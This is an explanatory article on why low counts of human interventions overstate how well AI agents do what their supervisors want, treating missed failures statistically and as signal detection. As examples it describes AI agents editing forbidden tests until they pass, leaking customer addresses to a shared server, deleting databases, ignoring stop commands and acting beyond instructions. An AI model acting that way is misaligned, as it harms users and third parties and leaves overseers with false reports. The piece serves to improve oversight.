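# Undetected failures in human intervention counts: what a low count shows and how to correct it

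## What an intervention count records and what it leaves out

An AI agent uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, such as editing files, running programs or filling in web forms. Users usually supervise agents by watching the work as it happens or reviewing it afterwards, and they step in when something looks wrong. An intervention is a logged act by which the supervisor stops, corrects or overrides the agent, and an intervention count is the number of such acts over some amount of work. The count leaves out failures that nobody notices, so it can be low because the agent rarely fails or because the supervisor rarely notices when it does. People nevertheless often take a low count as a sign that the agent does what they want.

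In an invented session, a developer asks a coding agent to correct the dates on a shop's invoices. The agent's standing instructions forbid changes to existing tests. The agent starts by rewriting the wrong module, and the developer notices the file name, stops the agent and points it to the right module. An hour later a test fails, and the agent edits the test until it passes. The developer misses the edit while skimming a long list of changes. To check its work, the agent then copies a few hundred customer addresses into a debugging file on a server that outside contractors can read. The developer's screen doesn't show that file. The invoices now have the right dates, the developer accepts the work, and the log contains one intervention.

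A failure is an action or result that meets some stated standard for needing intervention, whether or not anyone noticed it. By that definition, the agent failed three times. The edited test and the copied addresses are missed failures, since neither led to a logged intervention. Supervisors can also step in when there was no failure, which is a false intervention. Interpreting a count involves three quantities. The failure rate, λ, is the number of failures per unit of work, such as a session or an hour. The exposure, T, is the amount of work over which someone counted interventions. The detection probability, p, is the chance that a failure leads to a logged intervention. The log of the invoice session contains an intervention for only one of the three failures, but a single session is far too little data to estimate p.

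### From a failure to a log entry

A failure reaches the log only if it leaves a visible trace, the supervisor looks at the trace, recognises it as a failure and acts on it, and the action is recorded. Each of these five steps has its own chance of success, and p is the product of those chances. The made-up chances below show how losses accumulate across the steps for 100 failures.

| Step | Chance, given the step before | Failures left |
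|---|---|---|
| Visible | 4/5 | 80 |
| Looked at | 3/4 | 60 |
| Recognised | 2/3 | 40 |
| Acted on | 3/4 | 30 |
| Recorded | 5/6 | 25 |

So p = 0.25, although no single step loses more than a third of the failures that reach it. Even if every step let nine in ten through, p would be only 0.59. The multiplication does not require the steps to be independent, because each chance applies only to failures that got through the step before. But p is an average over kinds of failure. It may have been close to 1 for the wrong module and close to 0 for the copied addresses, in which case 0.25 is a poor estimate for both.

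In practice, failures drop out of the count at every one of these steps. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 publicly reported incidents into 12 kinds of breakdown, several of which match a step in the table. In one incident, a person asked an agent to tidy a desktop and could not see which files it was removing until a folder with some 15 years of family photographs had gone. In another, an agent wrote a login check with reversed logic, which let in the people it should have kept out. The code was there to read, but nobody recognised the fault, and more than 170 applications shipped with it. These cases show that a step can fail but not how often it does, because an incident enters a public repository only after somebody has noticed it. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, reports that users typically catch errors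 only when they actively inspect the output.

A supervisor may recognise a failure and still be unable to act on it. One coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. Wang and colleagues describe another that kept deleting a woman's email while she repeatedly told it to stop.

Or the supervisor may decide that stepping in is not worth the trouble. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, a paper on robots that learn from human corrections, give a formula for this decision. In simplified notation,

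P(intervene) = Φ(G − c),

where G is how much better the supervisor's own action would be than the action they expect from the robot, c is the effort of stepping in, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. A robot arm moving towards a glass jar draws more interventions than one moving towards a plastic jar, because more is at stake and G is larger. Suppose G is 1.5. With c at 0.5 the supervisor steps in 84% of the time, and with c at 2.5 only 16% of the time, for the same robot doing the same thing. G also depends on what the supervisor expects the robot to do, since in this model they decide before they see the action. A failure that takes them by surprise gives them no reason to step in.

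Deciding what to record as an intervention can change the count more than any other step. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026), a group of agents translated six programs and asked for human help 125 times. Another agent, standing in for the user, settled 96 of these requests, and the other 29 reached a person. The paper reports those 29 as its number of interventions. Ten of them only clarified the task, and six corrected an agent that had gone off track. The count excludes four quick restarts. It would be 6 if it included only the corrections, 33 if it added the restarts, and 125 if it included every request for help. Counts from real coding sessions vary similarly. In the *SWE-chat* data for Claude Code, users interrupted the agent in 3.5 to 5.2% of turns but objected in a message after roughly 46% of prompts, so a log of interruptions alone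 would hold about a tenth of the objections.

*SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a project that simulates users of coding agents, has a usable rule for which user messages count as pushback. A message counts if the user says the agent got something wrong, stops it before it finishes, or changes the approach because of what the agent did. A question counts if it casts doubt on a choice the agent made. Answering the agent's question, giving the next step, or adding information the agent could not have had does not count. The rule would still need to cover stop commands that fail to stop anything, because a log of human objections should include them.

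### Why people read the count as evidence of alignment

Alignment with human preferences means, roughly, that an agent's behaviour matches what the people concerned want. Korkmaz and Bıyık infer that if a person chose not to intervene, "the robot's actions were already good enough". Users seem to reason similarly. *Wink* (2026), a paper on correcting coding agents automatically, reports that they regard a task as a success when the agent fulfils the request correctly, efficiently and with as much autonomy as possible, so each correction makes the task slightly less successful. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) likewise reports a fall from 5.4 to 3.3 interventions per session alongside a rising success rate.

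Logging interventions takes almost no effort, since the software does it anyway, and the log covers real work, including the half-formed requests and changes of mind that test suites leave out. Most importantly, an intervention can reveal a preference that nobody had written down. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), participants asked an agent to buy toothpaste without naming a brand, and realized they cared about the brand only when they saw the agent choose the wrong one. An assessor with a checklist would have passed that purchase. People's objections also match the preferences they report in surveys. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of software developers, found that they step in mainly when an agent departs from the intent, scope or direction of the task. Respondents who had stepped in over changes beyond the request were also more likely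 to want the agent to check with them before it left the original plan.

These are reasons to take an entry seriously, but entries are noisy. People sometimes take over before anything has gone wrong, as the web-agent participants did to prevent mistakes they could not have undone. Their corrections are also not always improvements. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised simulated robots, and their corrections were better than the robot's own action in only 51.8 to 69.9% of cases, by the study's measure of how well each action served the task.

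In Korkmaz and Bıyık's model, a supervisor is likely not to intervene whenever they expect too little gain to justify the effort. The robot's action being good enough is only one possible reason for that. In their simulations, Korkmaz and Bıyık tuned c so that the simulated supervisor took over in less than 30% of the robot's steps, so the lack of intervention partly reflected their choice of c.

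The *SWE-chat* data suggest that this matters outside simulations. Users pushed back about equally often whether they shared the coding with the agent or left practically all of it to the agent (vibe coding). But a code scanner found 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 lines in the vibe-coded work and 0.15 in the shared work, a threefold difference that the pushback rates did not reflect. The tasks may have differed, and scanners sometimes flag code that has no real flaw.

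### Censoring, truncation, thinning and misclassification

An intervention log is censored in one sense, but the failures it misses are not censored observations. *Modeling observations with a detection limit using a truncated normal distribution* defines a censored observation as one whose value is known only to lie above or below a specific limit. For example, a laboratory that cannot measure less than two micrograms of a substance reports "below two", and the sample stays in the data. A three-hour session without an intervention is censored in the same way, because the time to the first intervention is some unknown number greater than three hours. The count also resembles a censored value if none of the logged interventions was false, because the number of failures is then at least the number of entries. A missed failure is different because nobody knows that it happened, so nobody can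 place it on one side of a limit.

Truncation means that a case never enters the data. *Modeling truncated and censored data with the diffusion model in Stan* points out that truncated data lack even a count of the missing cases. *Survival Models for Predictive Maintenance and Remaining Useful Life* gives the example of a power company that began monitoring its transformers in 1980. It has no record of the ones that failed before then, so its old transformers look sturdier than they were. Intervention data are truncated when whole sessions are missing. *SWE-chat* holds only sessions that developers agreed to record and then published, and its success score averages 73.2 out of 100. If 20% of all sessions were missing because users had abandoned them as worthless, and those sessions scored 0, the true average would be 58.6.

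Thinning describes how individual failures go missing from a recorded session. Each failure is recorded with probability p, regardless of its size. Ten recorded interventions correspond to about 40 failures if p is 0.25 and about 20 if p is 0.5. The log would be the same in both cases, so p has to be estimated from other evidence, such as planted failures or an audit. Planted failures are inserted deliberately to test whether the supervisor notices them. An audit is a later, closer review that includes work where the supervisor did not intervene.

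When we count sessions instead of failures, missed failures cause misclassification, because a session in which every failure is missed is recorded as clean. Suppose 60 of 200 sessions contain exactly one failure, p is 0.25, and there are no false interventions. The log flags 15 sessions and lists 185 as clean, but 45 of those 185, nearly one in four, contain a failure. These 45 sessions are mislabeled; no session is missing and no value lies beyond a limit. Sessions with several failures are less likely to be mislabeled, but the risk is still high. With three failures, as in the invoice session, and the same p for each, all three would go unnoticed 42% of the time.

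Statistical methods for censored data, applied to the time until the first intervention, properly account for sessions that ended early. They don't correct for missed failures, because they estimate the time to the first failure that somebody noticed. Suppose an agent fails at random moments, on average once every 10 hours (λ = 0.1 per hour), and the supervisor catches each failure with probability p = 0.25. It takes four failures on average for the supervisor to catch one, so the mean time to the first intervention is 1/(pλ) = 1/(0.25 × 0.1) = 40 hours. Anyone who reads that figure as the mean time between failures overestimates it by a factor of four. A 20-hour trial would have a 61% chance of no intervention but only a 14% chance of no failure.

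Even this calculation assumes that the supervisor notices a failure either immediately or never. People in the *Q-OIL* study tended to take over when the robot's progress stalled, which can happen some time after the mistake that caused the stall.

### Which failures count as missed

So far, what counts as a failure has depended on "some stated standard". A reference standard is the rule or procedure for deciding, independently of the intervention log, whether a failure occurred. At least three are available. The first counts an action as a failure if this particular supervisor would have stopped it had they seen it. The second counts it if a fully informed supervisor would stop it, meaning someone who knows what the action does, whom it affects and what the agent will do next. The third counts it if it breaks a written instruction. The three standards mostly agree on obvious failures but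 differ on three kinds of case.

Agents repair some errors by themselves. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors from recorded benchmark runs on websites and desktop applications. The agent corrected 725 of them without outside help. The share was 54.8% on tasks that included desktop software and 32.8% on purely web-based tasks, and the median repair took two and three steps respectively. In one run, the agent meant to click the departure field on an airline's site but clicked the address bar, typed the airport code there, noticed the mistake and went back. No written instruction covers this error, but a supervisor who saw the wrong click would have had every reason to stop the agent, so it is a failure by the first standard. A fully informed supervisor would have known that the repair was coming and let the agent continue, unless the error did something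 that could not be undone.

The next case is a breach that the user would have accepted. Wang and colleagues describe a journalist who asked an agent to find cheap eggs and objected when he discovered that it had bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. A different user might have written "buy nothing without asking" and still been pleased to find the eggs at the door. That user would not have stopped the purchase, even though it broke their instruction, and more information, except perhaps the price, would probably not have changed their mind.

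The last kind of failure is harm to someone the user never sees. In another of the incidents, an agent testing what it could do with a booking system removed a stranger from a waiting list. When asked to undo this, it reported that it could not restore the place. A supervisor who saw the command would very likely have thought it routine, because seeing an action does not necessarily reveal its effect. A fully informed supervisor would know that a stranger had lost their place and would stop the agent. This verdict assumes that the informed supervisor cares about strangers, a moral assumption that anyone using the standard should state. A written instruction helps only if its author anticipated the case.

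The effect on p can be large. Suppose a month's log records 12 interventions, all in response to events that are failures by every standard, and an audit finds 44 more events in which no one intervened. Suppose also that the written instructions cover neither the repaired errors nor the harm to third parties.

| Event | Number | This supervisor | Fully informed supervisor | Written instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
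| Plain failure, stopped | 12 | counts | counts | counts |
| Plain failure, missed | 8 | counts | counts | counts |
| Error the agent repaired | 20 | counts | no | no |
| Breach the user accepts | 10 | no | no | counts |
| Unseen harm to a third party | 6 | no | counts | no |
| All failures | | 40 | 26 | 30 |
| p | | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The supervisor did the same work in all three columns. Counting the repaired errors changes p the most, and the figures from Duan and colleagues suggest that this is realistic. If a supervisor had stopped 300 of the 678 errors that the agents in their data left unrepaired, p would be 0.44 without counting the repaired errors and 0.21 after counting them.

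The top row of the table can also change. Some of the 12 stopped failures may have been errors the agent was about to repair, and by the informed standard those interventions would be false. Nobody can tell which ones, because the supervisor stopped the agent before it could repair them.

The informed standard seems the best of the three for judging whether an agent does what people want, because only it reliably counts harm that the supervisor could not have understood from the screen. It also takes the most work, since somebody has to reconstruct what the agent did, and informed people may disagree. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh report a case from a biology laboratory where researchers asked an agent for the average speed of a group of flies. The answer fell within the accepted range, so the team thought the run had succeeded. On a closer look, they found that the agent had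 used one fly in place of the whole group, and that it happened to move at nearly the average speed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong", but a customer who only wanted the number might have accepted it.

Written instructions are easier to apply and give more repeatable verdicts, so they are a useful second measure as long as nobody mistakes them for the user's wishes. Evaluators should choose their standard before opening the log. They can list repaired errors and accepted breaches in separate columns so that readers who prefer another standard can recalculate p.

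## What a low count shows when some failures are missed

Once evaluators have settled which events count as failures, they can work out what log a given failure rate would produce. Suppose the agent's failures arrive at an average rate of λ per session, independently of one another. The number of failures in T sessions then follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of scattered events, with mean λT. Suppose also that each failure has the same chance p of reaching the log, whatever happens to the others. The chance of exactly k entries is a sum over every number of failures n that could lie behind them:

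P(k entries) = Σₙ P(n failures) × P(k of the n reach the log)

= Σₙ [e^(−λT) (λT)^n / n!] × [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] p^k (1 − p)^(n−k)

= e^(−λpT) (λpT)^k / k!

In the middle line, n! cancels and the terms for the missed failures add up to e^(λ(1−p)T), which leaves the last line. This is again a Poisson distribution, with mean λpT. Statisticians call this a thinned Poisson process. With λ = 0.04, p = 0.25 and 1,000 sessions, the agent fails about 40 times and the log holds about 10 entries.

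Stoner, Economou and Drummond (2018), in *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data*, apply this model to tuberculosis in Brazil and give the matching result for unreported cases. In the notation used here, the number of missed failures is Poisson with mean λ(1 − p)T. At the rates above, 100 sessions will produce on average one logged failure and three missed ones, and the log will be empty 37% of the time. The number missed is independent of the number logged, so someone who already knows λ and p and then sees an empty log should still expect three missed failures. When λ is unknown, an empty log can be evidence that λ is low, but for a given λ and p it doesn't indicate that fewer failures were missed in this batch of work.

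### The log fixes only the product

λ and p enter the formula only as a product, so any two pairs with the same product predict the same log. Ten entries in 1,000 sessions fit all of the following equally well.

| λ (failures per session) | p | Expected failures | Expected missed failures | Chance of exactly 10 entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 12.5% |
| 0.04 | 0.25 | 40 | 30 | 12.5% |
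| 0.20 | 0.05 | 200 | 190 | 12.5% |

Another 100,000 sessions would pin down λp very precisely but still not favour one row over another, because λ and p are not identifiable from the count. Gadrich and Katriel (2017), in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, describe the factory version, in which an inspector overlooks some of the defects. The factory can adjust its estimated defect rate if it knows the inspector's detection rate, but otherwise no amount of inspection by that one person will yield a reliable estimate. Brennan, Bannick and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data*, add that p = 1 always fits, with λ equal to the observed rate. Anyone who reads an intervention count directly as a failure rate is assuming that p = 1, usually without realising it.

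A Bayesian analysis that assumes ignorance of both the detection probability p and the failure rate λ also fails. *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses* (Bradshaw and Blei, 2024) describes a 1998 result by Moreno and Girón. If every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, and λ has one of the standard uninformative priors, the expected value of λ after seeing the data is infinite. Halving p doubles the failure rate needed to explain the same count, and a uniform prior puts enough weight on tiny values of p to make the average infinite.

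More structure in the data helps separate p from λ only under conditions that an intervention log seldom meets. Mottier, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Using Temporal Replication and Partial Pooling to Improve Practical Identifiability*, study the problem in public sightings of animals, where people record only some of the animals present. They prove that a constant p cannot be separated from λ. If p varies from place to place with something that doesn't affect the number of animals, the two can sometimes be separated in principle, provided the model has the right mathematical form. Even then, they are nearly impossible to separate when p is low everywhere, because the formula for p behaves almost like another multiplier on λ. A long series of counts can also carry information about p, but *Comment on "Under-reported data analysis with INAR-hidden Markov chains"* (2018) shows that this depends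 on correctly specifying how one period's true count affects the next.

A low count can be corrected with information from outside the count. Stoner and colleagues based their prior for the reporting rate on figures such as estimates that Brazil detected between 84 and 91% of its tuberculosis cases. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) uses duplicate reports. The first report of an incident establishes that it exists, and the number of further reports shows how readily residents report. An intervention log normally has no duplicates, because a single supervisor stops a failure once. Planted failures or a second reviewer can supply the missing information.

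### Adding false interventions

If the supervisor also makes φ false interventions per session on average, independently of the failures, the count is Poisson with mean (λp + φ)T. Particle counts from a satellite depend on the same three things: a signal, the efficiency of the detector, and a background of counts from other sources. *Empirical Validation of a New Data Product from the Interstellar Boundary Explorer* (2023) uses simulated counts to show how hard it is to tell which of these a model has wrong.

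In coding sessions φ may be large. Anthropic had its model Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code. The user had received enough help to continue alone in 7% of them, wanted to take the next step personally in another 7%, and was changing the requirements in 5%. Few people would call these failures, and together they make up 19% of the interruptions. Another 17% came because the agent was slow, hanging or excessive, which only some standards would count as failures.

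Stoner and colleagues treat a recorded count as a lower bound on the true number of cases, as people often do with under-reported data. That bound no longer holds when the log includes false interventions. Suppose an agent fails 10 times in 1,000 sessions, and the supervisor catches five of the failures but also steps in 20 times without cause. The log then holds 25 entries for 10 failures. The count is a lower bound again only after someone has checked each entry against the reference standard and removed the false ones. Doubtful entries have to be removed too, since one wrongly kept entry could push the total above the true number. This check takes much less work than a search for missed failures because it covers only the entries already in the log. *A Unified Bayesian Framework for Modeling Measurement Error in Multinomial Data* (2023) lists it as one of three general remedies for false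 positives, along with prior knowledge of the error rates and separate data for calibrating them.

False interventions are less of a problem for an upper limit. The rate of noticed failures, λp, cannot exceed the rate of all interventions, λp + φ, so an upper limit on the rate of all interventions is also an upper limit on the rate of noticed failures. There is no need to remove the false interventions from the count first.

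### Zero interventions

Under the model, n sessions produce an empty log with probability e^(−λpn). The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would have given an empty log less than a 5% chance. Setting e^(−λpn) to 0.05 gives λpn ≈ 3, so the 95% upper limit on the rate of noticed failures, λp, is about 3/n. This formula is called the "rule of three". In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) credited it to Hanley and recommended it, for samples of more than 30 patients, to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

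The limit on all failures follows on dividing by p:

λ ≤ 3/(np)

| p | Upper limit on λ after 1,000 clean sessions | Clean sessions needed for a limit of 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 1,000 |
| 0.3 | 1% | about 3,300 |
| 0.05 | 6% | 20,000 |
| 0.01 | 30% | 100,000 |

If p could be as low as zero, the clean record sets no useful limit. A team that can show p is at least 0.05 can claim the 6% but no lower figure.

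*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells medical reviewers to ask two questions about any study that reports no harm: how thorough were its detection methods, and how many patients did it follow for how long? The rule of three addresses only the second question. *Missing data as data* similarly distinguishes a city where 99% of residents say they had no burglary from one where 10% say so and the rest say nothing.

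Many records can show no events even where events occurred. In the data that Bradshaw and Blei analysed, 42% of the yearly college records showed no reported assaults, including records from colleges with as many as 36,000 students. A zero count can also result from observing too little. *Evaluating the potential of underwater television to contribute to marine litter assessments* describes a survey that filmed 87 strips of seabed and found no litter. A simulation at a plausible density of 100 items per square kilometre produced 100 empty strips in a row 22% of the time, because each strip covered so little area.

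The rule of three assumes that sessions are independent trials, and for agents they may not be. An agent that misreads one project's conventions is likely to fail repeatedly in that project while doing well in others. A thousand clean sessions spread over ten projects are then closer to ten trials than to a thousand. Even with p = 1, ten clean projects are consistent with the agent failing in up to about a quarter of all projects.

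A long log with no interventions, not even needless ones, suggests that the supervisor has stopped watching or that the software has stopped recording. Suppose supervisors of similar work intervene needlessly in one of every 200 sessions on average. In 1,000 sessions, we would expect five needless interventions, and the chance of none would be 0.7%.

People also misuse the limit by treating it as an estimate. Suppose a new agent has 100 clean sessions, which gives a limit of 3%, and an old one has a well-measured failure rate of 1%. Comparing the two figures makes the new agent look three times as likely to fail, although nothing has yet gone wrong with it. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against mixing limits with estimates in this way, and notes that the pessimism compounds when people combine several such limits. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role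 of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that it is better to be candid than conservative, by putting everything one knows into a prior and using the whole range of uncertainty that results.

### How far a clean record should move belief

Suppose a team has an agent that fails either in 0.1% of sessions or in 2%, and the team wants to know which. Bayes' rule gives

odds after the record = odds before × P(clean record if 0.1%) / P(clean record if 2%)

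The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the record favours the better agent. With 1,000 sessions and p = 0.5, an agent that fails in 0.1% of sessions produces 0.5 logged interventions on average, so the chance of none is e^(−0.5), or 61%. An agent that fails in 2% produces 10, and the chance of none is e^(−10), about 1 in 22,000. The ratio is about 13,000 to 1. Even a team that had put the chance of having the better agent at 1% should now put it above 99%.

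That result depends on p being 0.5 under both hypotheses. Suppose instead that the failures of an agent with the 2% rate are hard to see, and the supervisor notices only one in 40 (p = 0.025). Its expected number of logged interventions is 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.025 = 0.5, the same as for the better agent. The likelihood ratio is then exactly 1, so the trial should not change the team's beliefs. If p were 0.01 for the worse agent, the ratio would fall to 0.74, and a clean record would be slight evidence that the agent is the worse one.

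In practice the team won't know which of these situations it is in. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that a 2% agent's failures would be hard to see, with p = 0.025, and a 90% chance that p would be 0.5. The better agent is then about 10 times as likely as the worse one to produce a clean record, down from 13,000 times, because the worse agent would almost never produce one unless its failures were hard to see. Ten thousand more clean sessions would leave the ratio at 10, since a worse agent with hard-to-see failures produces clean records as often as the better agent does, however long the trial runs. If the chance of hard-to-see failures were 1% instead of 10%, the ratio could rise to about 100 but no higher.

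A team that began at even odds would now be 91% confident that it has the better agent. But if it has the worse one, the team should be 99.9% sure that the agent's failures are hard to see. The clean record almost rules out a bad agent whose failures this supervisor would catch, but it is only weak evidence against one whose failures the supervisor would miss.

### From few interventions to an aligned agent

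Written out in full, the popular argument from a low count runs as follows.

1. The log contains few interventions for the amount of work done.
2. So the supervisor noticed few failures.
3. So the agent committed few failures.
4. So the agent does what people want.

The step from 1 to 2 is fairly safe. False interventions can't undermine it, because they only add entries. It fails if supervisors notice failures but don't intervene, or if the software loses some of their interventions. Both happen, but interviewing the supervisors and checking the software would reveal most cases.

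The step from 2 to 3 requires a value of p, which the log doesn't contain, and that value must be averaged over failures rather than sessions. Suppose half of an agent's sessions are easy, with 0.01 failures per session and p = 0.8, and half are hard, with 0.05 failures per session and p = 0.2. Averaged over sessions, p is 0.5. But most failures happen in the hard sessions, where p is low, so only 30% of all failures reach the log. An evaluator who divided the count by 0.5 would estimate 0.018 failures per session instead of 0.03. This pattern is quite likely in real use. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of agent actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, so people were less involved in the work where one would expect more failures.

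Step 3 is easier to defend for software failures that break something, because these tend to be discovered. Code crashes, tests fail, and colleagues review the changes, and Anthropic remarks that software is unusually easy to supervise for such reasons. But somebody still has to connect the crash with the agent's session and enter it in the log, perhaps weeks later, and most intervention counts stop when the session does. This defence also doesn't cover the customer addresses in the debugging file, because the program runs normally with a copy of them on the wrong server.

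Step 4 would be doubtful even if the supervisor saw everything. A failure rate counts a wrong click the same as a deleted database, so an agent with very few failures may still have done something its user would never have accepted. A claim about what an agent does in general also covers work it hasn't done yet. An agent that has only fixed small bugs may have had little opportunity to do anything its user would object to, so its record is weak evidence of how it would handle a company's payroll. Failures can also mislead in the other direction, because an agent may understand perfectly what its user wants but lack the skill to do it.

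The argument is therefore incomplete, but with solid evidence that p is high for every kind of failure that matters, step 3 follows and step 4 becomes reasonable for similar work.

### When a trend is readable

The best defence of intervention counts gives up on levels and looks at changes. If the same supervisor misses three failures in four this month and three in four next month, p cancels when one month's count is divided by the other's:

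λ₂p / λ₁p = λ₂ / λ₁

A falling count then means a falling failure rate, even if nobody knows p. Ecologists face the same limit. *Bias Correction in Species Distribution Models* (2014) points out that sightings can, at best, show where a species is relatively more common, not how common it is anywhere. On this reading, the fall in Anthropic's internal figures from 5.4 to 3.3 interventions per session in about four months would mean that failures fell by 39%.

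That holds only if p has stayed the same, and p can change even when the supervisor doesn't. Suppose an agent makes 4 obvious and 4 subtle failures per 100 sessions, and the supervisor catches 80% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. The supervisor then logs an average of 3.6 failures per 100 sessions. If a new version makes only 1 obvious failure and still makes 4 subtle ones, the supervisor logs 1.2. The count has fallen by two-thirds, but failures have fallen by only three-eighths, from 8 to 5, because p has dropped from 0.45 to 0.24. Developers tend to fix the failures that people complain about, so we should expect p to drop like this whenever an agent improves.

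The logging rules and the unit of work also have to stay the same. In Claude Code, the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, while the typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds. A count per turn therefore covers more work than before in the longest turns. False interventions have to be removed from the count, or at least stay constant. If 2 of Anthropic's interventions per session were false throughout, noticed failures fell from 3.4 to 1.3, a drop of 62%, compared with 39% for all interventions. If users instead became less fussy and false interventions fell from 2.4 to 0.3, noticed failures stayed at 3.0.

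There is evidence that supervision changes with experience. Anthropic reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, compared with more than 40% for people with around 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rise from 5% to about 9% of turns. Less checking beforehand should lower p, but more practised supervision while the agent works should raise it, and these figures don't show which effect is larger.

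*Identification issues in some double-index models for non-negative data* (Papadopoulos and Santos Silva, 2012) shows that, in a widely used model of under-reporting, exactly the same data can result from people becoming better at reporting or from people becoming worse at it while events become more frequent. If we ignore false interventions, the rise from 5 to 9% fits a constant 0.2 failures per turn, with p improving from 0.25 to 0.45. It fits equally well if failures rise from about 0.07 to 0.16 per turn and p falls from 0.75 to 0.55. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may have sharper instincts about when to step in, which would raise p, or may be giving the agent harder tasks, which would raise the failure rate.

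The campus data show how assuming a stable p can mislead. Between 2014 and 2018, reported assaults grew by nearly 50% while the student population hardly changed. If the reporting rate had been stable, assaults would also have grown by nearly 50%. Bradshaw and Blei's model instead suggests that the reporting rate rose, which would be an improvement. Their conclusion depends on the national survey data they used in the model, because the reports alone could not show whether assaults or the reporting rate had risen.

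Knowing that p is stable is a form of outside information, and it can greatly improve estimates. Mottier and colleagues simulated up to 20 years of sightings in which observers recorded only about 3% of the animals at a typical place. When they assumed that detection levels were similar from year to year, extra years of data generally improved the estimates, with most of the gain in the first five to ten. When they treated each year's level as unrelated to the others, some estimates were off by more than 100%.

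The defence requires only a bound on how far p has moved, because the true failure rate changes by the same factor as the count, multiplied by p₁/p₂. If noticed failures drop from 50 to 5 over the same amount of work and p has at worst halved, failures have dropped by at least 80%, apart from chance variation. Anthropic's smaller drop would disappear if p had fallen from 0.5 to 0.31. As further evidence, success on Anthropic's most difficult internal tasks doubled over the same months, but Claude did the scoring, and the success rate covers only those tasks while the intervention figure averages over all sessions. A large drop over a few weeks, with the same supervisors doing the same kind of work, is probably real, but a modest drop over several months, while users grow more trusting and the agent takes on longer jobs, could easily come from a change in p.

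Three interventions in 1,000 sessions put the 95% upper limit on noticed failures at about 0.8% of sessions, whatever the value of p. The calculation uses the same reasoning as the rule of three and also requires sessions to be separate trials. The limit is useful if the concern is that the agent will open the wrong module, because this supervisor spots wrong modules nearly every time. But if the same supervisor would notice only one data leak in a hundred, three interventions are compatible with a leak in most sessions. A low count establishes that failures of the kind this supervisor notices and acts on are rare in this kind of work.

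## Why supervisors miss failures

In recent experiments, people supervising AI agents caught about 40% to 75% of the failures researchers showed them. How many they catch depends on how well they can tell failures from sound work and how suspicious they have to be before they act. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish signals from noise, separates these two influences. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task, drawing on Langer and colleagues (2024).

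### Sensitivity and criterion

The theory assumes that each piece of work looks more or less suspicious to the supervisor. Some sound work looks odd and some failures look fine, so the two overlap. In the standard version, suspicion follows a normal distribution for sound work and another, with the same spread but a higher average, for failures. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, k, is the level of suspicion at which the supervisor steps in, measured upwards from the average for sound work. Then

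p = Φ(d′ − k) and f = Φ(−k),

where f is the share of sound work in which the supervisor intervenes needlessly and Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution.

Both supervisors in the table below have d′ = 1.5, and each watches 1,000 sessions, of which 100 contain a failure.

| Supervisor | k | p | Failures stopped | False interventions | Logged interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wary | 1 | 0.69 | 69 | 143 | 212 |
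| Trusting | 2 | 0.31 | 31 | 20 | 51 |

The wary supervisor logs four times as many interventions as the trusting one and misses 31 failures, while the trusting one misses 69. The two are equally good at telling failures from sound work, even though the trusting supervisor's interventions are more often justified (61% against 33%).

A count alone can't show which kind of supervisor produced it. An experiment that includes both failures and sound work can, because it measures p and f separately. d′ can then be calculated as z(p) − z(f), where z is the inverse of Φ. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports the figures needed for this. Each of its 80 volunteers approved or refused 12 actions proposed by an agent, six of which broke a restriction set by the user. In one scenario, the user allowed the agent to send an auditor only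 summary totals, and the agent asked to send a file built from the raw invoice rows. The request named a permitted tool and an approved recipient, so only the file's history showed that it broke the restriction.

With a conventional approval prompt, reviewers refused 45% of the forbidden actions and 8% of the legitimate ones. With a display that quoted the restriction and connected the pending action to the earlier steps, they refused 76% and 14%. By the formulas above, d′ rose from 1.26 to 1.77 and k fell from 1.38 to 1.07. The higher sensitivity alone would have raised refusals of forbidden actions to about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from a greater readiness to refuse. These values are approximate because they pool 20 people per display.

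### How much supervisors catch

The lowest measured rate comes from programming. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which broke a less obvious requirement but passed the automatic checks. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality, yet they fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%), from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest. A few people may have noticed a defect without managing to fix it, so the share that would have led to an intervention could be somewhat higher.

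Participants' confidence was little help in telling whether they had left the defect in place. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they had, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking supervisors whether they think they missed anything is therefore a poor way to estimate p.

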